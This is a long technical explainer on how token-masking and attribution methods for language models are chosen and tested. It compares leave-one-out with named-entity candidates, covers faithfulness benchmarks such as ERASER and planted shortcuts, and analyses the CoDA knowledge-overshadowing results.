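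Numbered labels are therefore a safer default for prompts about several people. The Keller prompt has only one person, so a generic label would work equally well. If it also described a colleague at another company, a generic label could leave the model unsure which employee the question meant. "Maria Keller" might then get a high score because the label had removed the link between the question and the right sentence. (Swapping in another real name preserves that link too, but investigators mainly use it to test whether a model has memorised the answer.)

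Labels may also be unfamiliar to the model, like the mask symbols discussed earlier, and they can reveal information about the words they replace. Replacing "African" with NATIONALITY still shows that the question restricts the researcher's origin, whereas deleting the word would not.

### Words that are not names

In the Keller prompt, the correct answer depends on "then moved" and "now". If the model answered "Northgate Bank", it might well have ignored one of these, but an entity tagger would select neither as a candidate for masking. The investigator could show that "Northgate Bank" in the prompt led to the wrong answer without learning why the model gave the old employer instead of the new one.

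The same thing happens in an example from Zhang and colleagues, where a model asked for a "famous singer in North Korea" names Kim Jong Un, a politician. They explain that "North Korea" overshadowed "singer". A typical named-entity tagger returns "North Korea", the dominant condition, but misses "singer", the condition the model ignored.

Suppose, with invented figures, that the model gives "Kim Jong Un" a probability of 0.40. Replacing "North Korea" with "a country" lowers it to 0.001, for a score of 5.99, and replacing "singer" with "person" raises it to 0.42, for a score of −0.05. An investigator who masks only names would correctly find that the country drives the answer. But they would never measure the effect of "singer", so they would miss the model's mistake, which is that the profession made almost no difference.

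In the African-researcher question it was the other way round, so a tagger finds whichever side of the conflict is a name.

The word a model overlooks is often not a named entity. When Zhang and colleagues tested OLMo, the words it ignored in their five example queries were "female", "male", "black", "homosexual" and "not". Asked who was *not* a theoretical physicist known for the theory of relativity, the model answered Albert Einstein. Most of the queries contain no names, so an entity tagger could easily return no candidates. In another of their examples, GPT-4o correctly said that a dead cat in Schrödinger's box had no chance of being alive, but it said 50% when given a longer version of the puzzle. The overlooked word was "dead", and the only name in the short version is "Schrödinger". Surprisingly, then, candidates from entity taggers did about as well as single tokens when Zhang and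 colleagues used them to correct such errors.

Named-entity taggers also miss instructions and formatting. In the request for a Shakespearean itinerary for Japan without commas, a tagger might return "Japan" and "Shakespearean" but not the instruction to avoid commas, which the model broke. It would also skip line breaks and quotation marks, which can affect an answer.

A named entity can also be too large a unit to mask. Zhang and colleagues asked DeepSeek-V3 who wrote a paper whose title begins "Scaling Laws vs Model Architectures". It answered "Kaplan", an author of a different, well-known paper on scaling laws. The researchers think "scaling law" overshadowed the rest of the title. A tagger that recognises titles might return the whole title as one span, and masking that span would remove the dominant phrase along with the rest. To separate their effects, the investigator would have to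 mask parts of the title.

Adding common nouns, adjectives, numbers and negations to the names can fill many of these gaps. A part-of-speech tagger, which labels words by their grammatical role, can find most of them. In the African-researcher question, the candidates would be "famous", "African", "researcher", "machine learning" and "area", if "machine learning" counts as one span. That takes six runs, half as many as a full sweep, and includes both sides of the conflict. This larger set would still miss "then" and "now" in the Keller prompt, since both are adverbs.

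### Whether "African" counts as a named entity

Tagging schemes differ on whether an adjective such as "African" is a named entity. *Annotation Guidelines for Answer Types* (Brunstein, 2002) describes a scheme with 29 types, written at BBN Technologies. One type covers nationalities, religions and political groups, including adjectives formed from place names, such as "American" and "European", so "African" qualifies. Another covers common nouns for people, such as "analysts" and "fans", which would make "singer" a candidate too. Most taggers have no type for these nouns.

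The Japanese research institute NICT's guidelines count job titles, such as "CEO" in "Microsoft CEO", and adjectives formed from place names as named entities, but exclude common nouns. The CoNLL competition had four types of named entity: people, organisations, locations and miscellaneous names. The *Europarl Named Entity Annotation Guidelines* (2013) include only the first three.

| Scheme | "African" | "singer" |
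|---|---|---|
| Brunstein | Yes, as a nationality or similar group | Yes, as a common noun for a person |
| NICT | Yes, as a nationality or similar group | No |
| CoNLL | Probably, as a miscellaneous name | No |
| *Europarl Named Entity Annotation Guidelines* | Probably not | No |

Two investigators could use the same model, prompt and score and still reach different conclusions if their entity taggers differ. One would mask "African" and find that it barely affected the answer, while the other would have nothing to mask because the tagger doesn't label "African" as an entity. Reports of results from entity-based selection should therefore name the tagger and list the entity types it recognises.

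A scheme with more entity types can still miss some terms. GROBID NER, an open-source tagger, has 27 classes, while most of its open-source counterparts have four or seven, according to its documentation. But even Brunstein's 29 types have no obvious place for "machine learning", and the guidelines exclude "now".

### When the tagger makes mistakes

If the tagger wrongly labels an ordinary word as a name, the investigator only wastes one run. Missing a name is more serious because that name is never masked, and a prompt with several names gives the tagger more chances to miss one.

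The winning system in the 2003 CoNLL competition found 88.5% of the names in its English test and 63.7% in its German test. If it missed names independently, it would find every name in a prompt with five names about 54% of the time in English and 10% in German. Current taggers do better, but a small error rate per name can still leave many prompts with an incomplete candidate set.

A tagger's accuracy also depends on the kind of text. The English data came from Reuters news articles, and a baseline that recognised only names from the training data found 51% of the names in the test. Part of a tagger's score on familiar news may therefore come from having seen the names before, which doesn't help it recognise a new company or an invented person. Prompts also often lack the capital letters and tidy sentences of edited news, so a tagger's published accuracy probably overstates how well it will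 find names in them.

The data used to train and test taggers contain mistakes too. Bernier-Colborne and Vajjala (2024), in *Annotation Errors and NER*, checked OntoNotes 5.0, the largest English collection for this purpose. They corrected about 10% of its sentences and changed the boundaries or type of about 8% of the names.

A tagger can recognise one mention of an entity and miss another. In an example from Suntwal and colleagues, the tagger recognised "Airbus A380" in a claim but missed "A380" in the evidence. Masking only the tagged mention would leave the other in the input. Searching the prompt for parts of each tagged name would find the missed mention. Combining the output of several taggers should also reduce misses, and each extra candidate requires only one more run.

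### Choosing entities in the answer instead

Liew, Tan and Abdul Majeed (2026) measured the effect of entity selection directly in *From Flat Facts to Sharp Hallucinations*, but they selected tokens in the answer, not in the prompt. They wanted to detect wrong answers that the model is confident in. Their method adds random noise to the embeddings of the question and measures how this changes the gradients, which show how the model's parameters would have to change to make the answer more likely. Large, unstable gradients suggest an error.

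Normally, a tagger picks out the main name in the answer, such as "Christopher Nolan" in "Inception was directed by Christopher Nolan", and the gradients are computed for that name alone. Liew and colleagues compared this with letting Llama 3 8B pick the key entities and with using the whole answer. The table gives the AUROC, the probability that a randomly chosen wrong answer gets a higher score than a randomly chosen correct one (0.5 for guessing).

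| Model and question set | Tagger picks entities | Language model picks entities | Whole answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B, TriviaQA | 0.763 | 0.732 | 0.757 |
| Llama 2 7B, SQuAD | 0.692 | 0.769 | 0.633 |
| Llama 2 7B, Natural Questions | 0.695 | 0.752 | 0.613 |
| Llama 3 8B, TriviaQA | 0.813 | 0.789 | 0.807 |
| Llama 3 8B, SQuAD | 0.774 | 0.738 | 0.758 |
| Llama 3 8B, Natural Questions | 0.771 | 0.739 | 0.739 |

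Using the whole answer instead of the tagger's choice lowered the AUROC in every row, by up to 8.2 percentage points, but by only about 0.6 points on TriviaQA. Liew and colleagues explain that TriviaQA answers are often little more than a name, while answers to the other questions tend to be full sentences, in which words like "the" and "was" dilute the signal.

The paper also concludes that any method of isolating the factual content should work, because the language model's choices did well. The table only partly supports this. The language model beat the tagger in two of the six rows but did worse in the other four, where it was also no better than using the whole answer.

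The size of the benefit from selecting entities is also uncertain. In a separate test, Liew and colleagues varied the amount of noise. With Llama 2, this alone changed the AUROC by about 11 points on SQuAD and 8 on Natural Questions, at least as much as entity selection did. Their default noise level gave the lowest AUROC on both datasets, so the benefit might differ at another level.

The experiment mainly gives someone masking a prompt another reason to track only the name in a long answer. It doesn't test whether the candidates in the prompt should be names. Liew and colleagues acknowledge that even their use of entities suits factual questions better than abstract reasoning, creative writing or code, where a whole idea may be wrong.

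## Testing whether the right tokens were found

Even a method that scores tokens at random produces a ranking, so an investigator needs a way to tell good rankings from bad ones. The correct ranking is usually unknown, because the investigator is masking the prompt to find out which words the model used. The usual test is to remove the top-ranked tokens and see whether the answer changes, or to keep only those tokens and see whether the answer stays the same.

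### Removing the top tokens or keeping only them

The standard names for the two versions come from DeYoung, Jain and colleagues (2019), in *ERASER*, a benchmark for text classifiers. If $r$ is the set of top-ranked tokens, then

$$\text{comprehensiveness} = P(y \mid x) - P(y \mid x_{\setminus r})$$

$$\text{sufficiency} = P(y \mid x) - P(y \mid r)$$

If the right tokens were found, comprehensiveness should be high, because removing them should make the answer much less likely. Sufficiency, despite its name, should be low, because those tokens alone should preserve most of the answer's probability.

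Suppose a model gives "Yoshua Bengio" a probability of 0.40 on the full African-researcher question, 0.02 with "machine learning" masked, and 0.01 when the prompt is only "machine learning". Comprehensiveness is 0.38, which is very good, but sufficiency is 0.39, which is very poor because lower is better. However, "machine learning" alone isn't a question, and a chat model would probably respond by explaining the field. The sufficiency test works better for classifiers, which choose from the same few labels whatever the input.

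Both results depend on how many tokens $r$ contains. *ERASER* therefore averages them over the top 1%, 5%, 10%, 20% and 50% of tokens, and reports the same averages for a random ranking. For a classifier of film reviews, LIME had a comprehensiveness of 0.187 and a sufficiency of 0.093, while the random ranking had a comprehensiveness of 0.058 and a sufficiency of 0.330.

A ranking can match human judgment and still fail to identify the tokens that drive the prediction. On articles about clinical trials, one classifier's attention weights agreed with the passages annotators marked much more closely than random scores did (0.506 against 0.014, where 1 is perfect). Yet removing the tokens with the most attention had almost no effect on the prediction (comprehensiveness of −0.002).

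Researchers still use these tests on language models. *Layer-wise Target Propagation* (2026), for example, sets the embeddings of either the top tokens or all the other tokens to zero and tracks the probability of the correct next token.

### Masking as both the method and the test

If $r$ is a single token, comprehensiveness is that token's leave-one-out score in plain probabilities. A test that removes one token at a time will therefore always favour leave-one-out, whatever its merits. *The Solvability of Interpretability Evaluation Metrics* (Zhou and Shah, 2022) proves this for two common tests: whether removing the top word changes the classifier's decision, and how well the scores correlate with the effects of removing each word separately. The table shows the paper's results for a film-review classifier. Its last columns cover two tests that remove several words.

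| Ranking | Decisions changed by removing the top word | Correlation with single-word effects | Share of words removed before the decision changes | Comprehensiveness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Leave-one-out | 26.4% | 1.000 | 40.6% | 0.509 |
| LIME | 25.5% | 0.527 | 28.1% | 0.682 |
| Shapley values | 23.0% | 0.369 | 36.1% | 0.612 |
| Direct search | 25.0% | 0.438 | 25.2% | 0.740 |
| Random | 3.4% | 0.004 | 72.3% | 0.218 |

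Leave-one-out necessarily ranks first in the first two tests, but it falls well behind the other methods when several words are removed at once. One likely reason is redundancy. In the review "This movie is great, superb and beautiful", removing one adjective leaves two others that also express praise.

The "direct search" row shows the method Zhou and Shah used to challenge the whole practice. If comprehensiveness and sufficiency measured the quality of a ranking, a program could search for the ranking that scores best, and nobody would need LIME or Shapley values. Their program tries every word in first place, keeps the 100 most promising options, tries every remaining word in second place, and so on. It took slightly less time than LIME and, as expected, scored best on comprehensiveness. They recommend using it because it also did reasonably well on most of the other tests.

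A good result on a removal test is decent evidence that the answer depended on the removed tokens. It is much weaker evidence that one ranking method is better than another, because a method may score well only because it alters the text in the same way as the test. The comparison of deletion with input marginalization had this problem too. Other tests can also be circular. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026) points out that if a test checks whether the scores add up to the total change in the output, methods designed to make them add up pass trivially.

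Removal tests also depend on how the model reacts to damaged text. In *Goodhart's Law Applies to NLP's Explanation Benchmarks*, Hsia, Pruthi and colleagues (2023) greatly improved a model's comprehensiveness and sufficiency scores without changing its predictions or explanations on ordinary test inputs. They could do this because shortened texts look different from ordinary ones, so a model can treat them differently. The manipulation was deliberate, but it shows that the scores can change while the model's normal behaviour stays the same.

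### Edits that keep the text natural

Kamahi and Yaghoobzadeh tried to avoid damaged text by having a second language model, the editor, rewrite the top-ranked tokens. They trained the editor on texts with 5–50% of the tokens masked, each followed by its correct label and the original text, so that it learned to fill gaps in a way that fits a label. The test then has four steps:

1. Record the classification and the runner-up label.
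2. Mask the top 10% of tokens.
3. Give the editor the masked text and the runner-up label, and have it fill the gaps.
4. If the classification doesn't change, mask another 10% and try again, up to 50%.

A better ranking of tokens should require fewer edits to change the classification. The table gives the average percentage of tokens masked for 200 texts per dataset, using the smallest of the three editors. Texts whose classification never changed count as 50%.

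| Ranking | Fine-tuned Gemma, film reviews | Fine-tuned Gemma, news | Instruction-tuned Gemma, film reviews | Instruction-tuned Gemma, news |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Size of the gradient | 33.5 | 42.9 | 41.4 | 46.6 |
| Leave-one-out | 35.5 | 42.0 | 40.8 | 45.0 |
| Shapley estimates | 44.1 | 44.0 | 43.6 | 46.1 |
| Random | 44.6 | 44.0 | 44.8 | 44.9 |

Leave-one-out clearly beat random scores on film reviews, but by only four percentage points for the instruction-tuned model. No method consistently beat random scores on news topics for that model. The margins may differ for larger, current models.

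Shapley estimates did better than leave-one-out on Zhou and Shah's comprehensiveness test but worse here, although both studies used sentences from the same collection of film reviews. The models and method details also differed, so the test may not be the only reason for the different results. Even so, a claim that one method is more faithful than another means little without the name of the test.

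Because the editor aims for a particular label, the test favours words that could change the decision if rewritten. Kamahi and Yaghoobzadeh also warn that the editor may exploit quirks of the classifier. They tested only classification; for an open question, the investigator would have to supply a rival answer, such as "Moustapha Cissé", in place of the runner-up label.

### Correcting for how many words remain

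Another way to soften the test is to remove tokens at random, with the odds based on their scores. A token with a score of 0.9 stays in 90% of the time, and one with a score of 0.1 stays in 10% of the time. If $\Delta$ is the distance between the model's next-token distributions for the full and the thinned text, and $\Delta_0$ is the distance when every embedding is zero, then the soft version of sufficiency is

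$$\frac{\max(0,\ \Delta_0 - \Delta)}{\Delta_0}$$

Here higher is better, and 1 means that thinning the text changed nothing.

In *Faithfulness Evaluation for Decoder-only LLM Attributions with Controlled Retained Information*, Huang and Chan (2026) found a serious flaw in this test. A method that gives high scores to everything keeps more of the text, so it does well even if the scores are meaningless. On film reviews with Llama 3.1 8B, random scores kept 80 words on average and came second out of eight methods. Value Zeroing, which is similar to leave-one-out but blanks each token's representation in turn, kept only 8 words and came last.

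Their correction raises every score to a power $\alpha$, chosen so that all methods keep the same expected share $\pi$ of the $m$ tokens:

$$\frac{1}{m}\sum_{i=1}^{m} s_i^{\alpha} = \pi$$

For example, two tokens with scores of 0.81 and 0.09 have an average score of 0.45. If $\pi$ is 0.6, then $\alpha$ is 0.5, and the scores become 0.9 and 0.3, with the tokens in the same order. Huang and Chan repeat the test for values of $\pi$ from 0.05 to 0.95 and report the area under the resulting curve.

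| Method | Expected words kept before correction | Rank before | Rank after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grad-ELLM (Huang and Chan's own) | 62 | 1 | 3 |
| Random | 80 | 2 | 8 |
| Integrated gradients | 18 | 3 | 4 |
| Attention weights | 17 | 7 | 1 |
| Value Zeroing | 8 | 8 | 2 |

The correction is an improvement because it puts random scores last, where they should be. But the corrected results are close together, from 0.551 for random to 0.603 for attention. On the matching version of comprehensiveness, random scores still beat five of the eight other methods on the same reviews. Across Huang and Chan's experiments, most methods had an advantage over random only when $\pi$ was above 0.5. They can't tell whether this is because the model needs a lot of context or because the methods put the top tokens in the wrong order.

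The number of network layers for Grad-ELLM was also chosen separately for each dataset and model, based on its results on these same tests. This makes its first place in average comprehensiveness less impressive.

### Leave-one-out as the reference

Some researchers use leave-one-out as the standard for judging methods that need less computation. *When LRP Diverges from Leave-One-Out in Transformers* (You, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) tests layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP) this way. LRP starts with the model's output score and works backwards one layer at a time, dividing the score among the inputs. LRP needs only one forward and one backward pass, however long the text.

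They argue for leave-one-out as the reference because its scores depend only on the function a model computes, while LRP's can also depend on the order of the steps. For example, a model might multiply three inputs, 2 × 3 × 4 = 24. One LRP rule splits the credit equally at each multiplication. If the model computes 2 × 3 first, the inputs get 6, 6 and 12. If it computes 3 × 4 first, they get 12, 6 and 6. With leave-one-out, each input gets 24 in either order, because setting any of them to zero changes the output from 24 to 0.

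The example also shows the limits of the reference. The leave-one-out scores add up to 72, but the total effect is only 24. The scores for the two facts about Alice, Bob and Charlie also add up to more than the total effect.

You et al. compared two forms of LRP on BERT classifiers. AttnLRP divides credit between the attention weights and the content they weight, while CP-LRP gives it all to the content. In the table, agreement is the correlation with leave-one-out scores. The removal result is the model's output when the least important tokens are removed first, minus its output when the most important are removed first, averaged over the removal steps. Higher is better.

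| Method | Agreement, short reviews | Removal result, short reviews | Agreement, long reviews | Removal result, long reviews |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Leave-one-out | 1.00 | 0.78 | 1.00 | 3.14 |
| AttnLRP | 0.22 | 0.83 | 0.25 | 6.36 |
| CP-LRP | 0.52 | 0.79 | 0.26 | 6.75 |
| Integrated gradients | −0.05 | 0.12 | 0.00 | −0.72 |

CP-LRP approximates leave-one-out much better than AttnLRP does on short reviews. On long reviews, however, both agree poorly with leave-one-out and do about twice as well as it on the removal test. Long reviews tend to repeat their opinions, so the likely explanation is that leave-one-out misses joint effects. (The long-review removal test also used chunks of 16 tokens, while the correlations used single tokens, which may account for part of the gap.)

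High agreement with leave-one-out shows that a faster method can predict what happens when one token is masked, but not that it found everything the model relied on. In the prompt that mentions both the Eiffel Tower and the capital of France, a method that gave each clue 0.02 would agree perfectly with leave-one-out, while one that gave each 0.35 would seem wrong. Low agreement is just as ambiguous, because it can also mean that the method is poor. Integrated gradients had almost no agreement with leave-one-out and did badly on removal too. A fairer reference would also include the effects of masking some pairs and larger groups of tokens.

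### Planting the cause

This circularity is easier to avoid if the experimenter decides in advance which token determines the answer. *Will You Find These Shortcuts?* (Bastings, Ebert and colleagues, 2021) did this with text classifiers. Its motivating example was a film review in which one method scored the name "eastwood" highest of all the tokens and two others scored it lowest, so a developer who suspected that the classifier relied on names could not have used the scores to check.

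They added made-up tokens to copies of some training examples and set the labels to match, so that, for instance, one token always meant "positive". They then checked that a classifier trained on the altered data was almost perfect on new examples with planted tokens, and that one trained on the original data did no better than chance on them. The accuracies were at least 99.7% and exactly 50%, so the planted tokens must have driven the first classifier's decisions.

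Multiplying the gradient by the input found a single planted token every time in an older type of network. When the label depended on two planted tokens appearing together, the method's precision fell to 0.76 on short film reviews and 0.35 on long ones.

Bastings and colleagues didn't test leave-one-out, but Zhou and Shah did in a similar experiment. Leave-one-out was perfect when they inserted a single word that gave away the label. When they changed many small words throughout the text, such as "a" to "the", its precision was only 0.40, compared with 0.27–0.28 for random scores and 0.54–0.63 for LIME. One would expect this if many clues point to the same label.

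An experimenter can avoid retraining an existing language model by putting the cause of its answer in the prompt. The experiment with malicious instructions in long documents worked this way. In *The Fragile Truth of Saliency*, Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2025) hide a sentence such as 'The password to get into the zone of Hagazin is "Yin"' in a long, irrelevant text and ask for the password. They first check that the model answers correctly, then compute the hit ratio, the share of the total score assigned to the system prompt, the hidden sentence and the question.

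| Method, on Mistral 7B | 1,000 tokens | 10,000 tokens |
|---|---|---|
| Equal scores for all tokens | 7.2% | 0.7% |
| AtMan, which suppresses attention to tokens | 20.2% | 3.1% |
| Learned attention scores (Cohen-Wang and colleagues) | 20.4% | 5.6% |
| Attention bias optimisation (the benchmark paper's own method) | 45.3% | 15.4% |

Zhang, Wang and colleagues' conclusion that existing methods collapse in long prompts is too strong, because the tiny scores of thousands of irrelevant tokens can add up to a low hit ratio even when a method ranks every relevant token first. If 72 relevant tokens each scored 1 and the other 9,928 each scored 0.1, the ranking would be perfect, but the hit ratio would be only 6.8%. By the table's figures, the average learned attention score of a relevant token was about 3.3 times that of an irrelevant one at 1,000 tokens, and 8.2 times at 10,000. A low hit ratio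 is a reasonable sign of a noisy heat map, but precision among the top tokens would better measure whether a method can find the password.

The hit ratio also favours the paper's own method, which searches for how much extra attention to give each token to make the answer most likely. The method penalises this extra attention, which pushes the scores of unneeded tokens towards zero.

Planted causes are also an imperfect test, because an invented password is unusually easy to isolate and experimenters can only plant causes they have thought of. A fair test of entity-based selection would include planted causes both in names and in words that entity taggers skip, such as "not" or "now".

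*Hessian-Enhanced Token Attribution (HETA)* (2026) instead uses the tokens that both GPT-4o and GPT-5 marked as supporting the answer. The two models disagreed on only about 8% of the candidates, but their agreement about which words should matter isn't evidence of which words a third model used. Both would probably mark "African" as important in the question about researchers, even though the model that answered "Yoshua Bengio" largely ignored it.

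### Finding the token and fixing the answer

A faithful ranking of tokens is neither necessary nor sufficient for correcting the model. Zhang, Wang and colleagues describe a problem about a dance class of 20 students, in which 20% take contemporary dance, 25% of the remaining students take jazz, and the rest take hip-hop. The model took 25% of all 20 students instead of the remaining 16, and answered that 55% take hip-hop instead of 60%. When the researchers increased its attention to the word "remaining", it answered correctly.

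They repeated this with 50 mathematics problems that the model had got wrong by misreading the text, and corrected its answers to 45 of them. But people chose the words to emphasise, so the experiment doesn't test whether any attribution method would have found them. They also report no control in which they emphasised other words in the same problems. Such a control would help show whether the particular word mattered or whether any disturbance might have made the model change its answer.

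If "remaining" was an overshadowed condition, a faithful ranking of what drove the wrong answer should put it near the bottom, and doing so would improve the ranking's comprehensiveness score. A method could therefore do well on every removal test and still be poor at finding the word that would correct the answer.

Tests based on correct answers have the opposite problem, because a method can score well by keeping text that supports the correct answer even if the model originally gave a wrong one. In another experiment, Zhang, Wang and colleagues deleted the 95% of tokens with the lowest scores and measured how often Qwen3-14B still answered questions about long documents correctly. Accuracy was 51.2% with their method and 36.2% with the next best. This resembles the sufficiency test, but that test measures whether the remaining tokens reproduce the model's original answer, even when it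 was wrong, as it was with "Yoshua Bengio".

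## Single tokens against named entities: the direct comparison

The only direct comparison of masking one token at a time with masking only named entities seems to be a small table in the appendix of *The Law of Knowledge Overshadowing*. Zhang and colleagues tested both in CoDA (Contrastive Decoding to Amplify Overshadowed Knowledge), a method that masks an ignored word and uses the result to correct the model's answer. On average, both led to equally accurate answers, but a method can improve answers without finding the word that the model ignored.

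### How one condition overshadows another

Knowledge overshadowing involves two prompts that share most of their words but have different answers, one of which is much more common in the training data. For example, a model has read "Actions speak louder than words" many times, and a user asks it to end the same proverb with "thoughts". If the model still writes "words", the familiar proverb has overshadowed the instruction. *Knowledge Overshadowing Causes Amalgamated Hallucination in Large Language Models* defines this as the case where

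$$P(y \mid A, B) \approx P(y \mid A)$$

Here $A$ is the dominant condition (the proverb) and $B$ is the overshadowed condition (the requested ending).

Zhang and colleagues measure the effect with a relative hallucination rate, $R$. It is the rate at which the model gives the common answer to the rare prompt, where it is wrong, divided by the rate at which it gives that answer to the common prompt, where it is right. If a model answers "words" to 45% of the rare prompts and 90% of the common ones, $R$ is 50%.

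They then trained models from scratch on random sequences of tokens, so that they could control how often each pattern appeared. $R$ rose with the logarithm of three quantities: the number of common examples for each rare one, the length of the prompt relative to its distinguishing part, and the size of the model. For the first of these, $P$, the law is

$$R(P) = \alpha \log \frac{P}{P_c}$$

where $\alpha$ and $P_c$ are constants. Going from 2 to 20 common examples per rare one therefore raises $R$ as much as going from 10 to 100. The fitted law predicted the rates of models fine-tuned on ordinary sentences with an average error of 8.0%, which is 4 percentage points if the true rate is 50%.

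The 2024 paper had already found a similar pattern with invented events. As the number of common examples per rare one increased from ten to a hundred, Llama 2 7B's rate rose from 45.7% to 70.5%. The rate for the much smaller Pythia 410M rose only from 16.5% to 26.3%, though the two models differ in more than size.

If the law holds, models are most likely to ignore a short condition, such as "singer" or "not", in a long prompt. Masking single tokens suits such conditions, which entity taggers often miss.

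### How CoDA corrects an answer

CoDA masks the candidates one at a time until the overshadowing indicator flags one. It then gives each plausible next token $y$ the score

$$\log P(y \mid X) - \log P(y \mid X')$$

where $X$ is the full prompt and $X'$ is the prompt with the flagged word masked. The masked prompt shows what the model would answer from the dominant condition alone, and the subtraction is meant to remove that bias.

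In the invented figures for the African-researcher question, the probabilities depend heavily on which word is masked. With the full prompt, "Yoshua" had a probability of 0.40 and "Moustapha" 0.10.

| Masked text | Score of "Yoshua" | Score of "Moustapha" | Which of the two CoDA prefers |
|---|---|---|---|
| African | −0.22 | 1.61 | Moustapha |
| famous | 0.29 | 0.29 | neither |
| machine learning | 3.00 | 1.61 | Yoshua |

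Masking "African" corrects the error, masking "famous" doesn't help, and masking "machine learning" makes CoDA favour the wrong answer. In principle, correcting the error depends on choosing the right words to mask.

CoDA scores escaping tokens, which are plausible only with the full prompt, the same way the indicator does. In the earlier example, this gives "Timnit" −3.91, the lowest score of the three names, whereas ordinary subtraction would give it 2.30, the highest. The rule can therefore suppress a name that "African" made much more likely.

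Most related methods subtract less aggressively. The general form that Lee, Park and Lim (2026), in *Two Views, Two Strengths*, build on is

$$\log P(y \mid X) + \gamma\,\bigl[\log P(y \mid X) - \log P(y \mid X')\bigr]$$

where $\gamma$ sets the strength of the contrast. As $\gamma$ grows, the ranking approaches CoDA's. With "African" masked, "Moustapha" overtakes "Yoshua" once $\gamma$ exceeds about 0.76. CoDA ignores the original probability apart from its plausibility cut-off, so an output would beat even "Moustapha" if masking cut its probability from 0.05 to 0.006.

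### The three tests

MemoTrap tests whether a model follows an instruction that conflicts with a familiar text. Zhang and colleagues used four of its tasks: ending proverbs with an unusual word, translating proverbs, avoiding hate speech, and answering multiple-choice questions on the history of science.

NQ-Swap pairs real questions with passages in which a different name has replaced the answer. One question is who plays Captain Phasma in a Star Wars film. The actor is Gwendoline Christie, but the passage names Paige O'Hara, and the model gets a point only for "Paige O'Hara". A high score means the model follows the passage even when it is false.

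Overshadow is Zhang and colleagues' own dataset. The comparison used its time task, which asks when invented events happened, such as "Rickard Macleod conducted groundbreaking research in psychology". The answer is a randomly assigned future year, 2028 in this example, and some years are much more common than others. A model could answer reliably only after training on these dates, so the researchers presumably fine-tuned it first, although they don't mention this in their account of the CoDA experiment.

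The model was Llama 2 7B Chat, from 2023. The score is exact match, the percentage of answers identical to the expected one.

### What the comparison found

Zhang and colleagues took candidates from four language-processing tools: Flair, NLTK, spaCy and StanfordNLP. They call sequential masking "vanilla". The baseline is greedy decoding, which always outputs the most likely next token, without masking. The last column, which is not in the original table, is the plain average of the other six.

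| Method | Proverb endings | Proverb translation | Hate speech | History of science | NQ-Swap | Overshadow | Mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Greedy decoding | 28.8 | 47.5 | 9.0 | 33.4 | 8.5 | 41.4 | 28.1 |
| CoDA, sequential masking | 41.9 | 56.2 | 16.0 | 38.9 | 26.8 | 65.0 | 40.8 |
| CoDA, Flair | 40.4 | 57.3 | 18.0 | 35.2 | 25.9 | 67.4 | 40.7 |
| CoDA, NLTK | 38.6 | 55.2 | 15.0 | 36.7 | 25.4 | 63.7 | 39.1 |
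| CoDA, spaCy | 42.0 | 56.4 | 18.0 | 37.5 | 28.3 | 66.2 | 41.4 |
| CoDA, StanfordNLP | 43.5 | 57.8 | 20.0 | 36.4 | 29.1 | 64.6 | 41.9 |

CoDA with sequential masking scores 12.7 points higher than greedy decoding on average. Sequential masking averages 40.8, and so do the named-entity taggers taken together. The individual taggers' averages range from 1.7 points below that figure to 1.1 above it, a spread of 2.8 points, so the choice of tagger matters at least as much as the choice between taggers and single tokens.

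The gain over greedy decoding is the best-supported result. In the main experiments, which used only sequential masking, CoDA also raised Mistral 7B's scores by 7.0 to 27.9 points. It beat four other correction methods on every task with both models.

The ranking of the candidate-selection methods is much less certain. NLTK trails sequential masking on every task. spaCy beats sequential masking on five of the six, but by only 0.1 and 0.2 points on the two proverb tasks. Sequential masking beats all four taggers on the history of science task. The order of the means also depends on the weighting, because four of the six columns come from MemoTrap. If the three tests count equally, Flair is 0.3 points ahead of sequential masking instead of 0.1 behind.

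The taggers' advantage over sequential masking averages only 0.4 points on NQ-Swap, where the decisive words are a name by design. If taggers helped by finding the decisive names, their advantage should be largest there, but it is larger on the hate speech task (about 1.8 points), where the decisive word is probably not a name. On the history of science, where the questions presumably mention plenty of scientists, the taggers average about 2.5 points less than sequential masking.

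Chance could easily produce differences of this size. Every score on the hate speech task is a whole number, as it would be if the test had 100 questions. If so, the largest gap between sequential masking and a tagger, 16.0 against 20.0, is four answers. Even if StanfordNLP's candidates corrected four answers and made none worse, a split that lopsided would happen by chance one time in eight.

The decoding could also make the results vary between runs. CoDA's formula selects the highest-scoring token, but according to the appendix, the researchers sampled the answers at a temperature of 0.6. They don't report error bars for the table or how many runs it covers.

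They also don't report how many model runs each strategy needed, although saving runs is the main practical reason to use a tagger. They don't say whether CoDA masked a tagged name as a whole or one token at a time. If it masked whole names, the comparison changed both which words CoDA tried and how much it masked at once, and the two effects could have cancelled out.

### How taggers could help with proverbs

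The most puzzling scores are those for proverb endings. All four taggers gained about 10 to 15 points over greedy decoding, even though a strict entity tagger would find no names in a prompt like "Write a quote that ends in the word 'thoughts': Actions speak louder than".

Some proverbs contain names, such as "Rome" in "Rome wasn't built in a day", but masking those names should do harm. Suppose the model gives the memorised ending "words" a probability of 0.70 and the requested ending "thoughts" 0.20. The table uses invented figures to compare masking the requested ending with masking part of the proverb.

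| Masked word | P("words") | P("thoughts") | CoDA score of "words" | CoDA score of "thoughts" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 0.70 | 0.20 | – | – |
| thoughts | 0.90 | 0.01 | −0.25 | 3.00 |
| louder | 0.30 | 0.40 | 0.85 | −0.69 |

Masking "louder" makes the proverb harder for the model to recognise, so the subtraction favours the ending that depended on recognising it. Masking "Rome" would favour "day" in the same way. Yet using StanfordNLP's candidates raised the score by 14.7 points, so CoDA corrected at least one answer in seven.

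One possible explanation is that the researchers used the tools for more than names. All four can also label parts of speech, and a list of nouns would include "thoughts". But the paper calls them "named entity extraction tools" and doesn't mention nouns. Another is that CoDA went back to sequential masking whenever a tagger found nothing. That would explain why the scores are so close, but it would also mean that on many prompts the table compares sequential masking with itself. The February 2025 preprint and the published version have the same table and almost the same description of it, and neither resolves the question. The published version doesn't link to code.

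A third possibility is that CoDA's contrast can improve a score even when it masks the wrong word. Zhang and colleagues conclude that their method is robust and finds the key token wherever the candidates come from, but the scores would be the same if the method often didn't need the key token.

This could happen through the form of the answer. A chat model might begin with "Sure! Here is a quote", which scores zero on exact match if the expected answer is a single word. Those opening words are about equally likely whichever word CoDA masks, so their contrast scores are close to zero, and an output that depends more on the prompt can score higher. The answer then gets shorter, which can raise its exact-match score.

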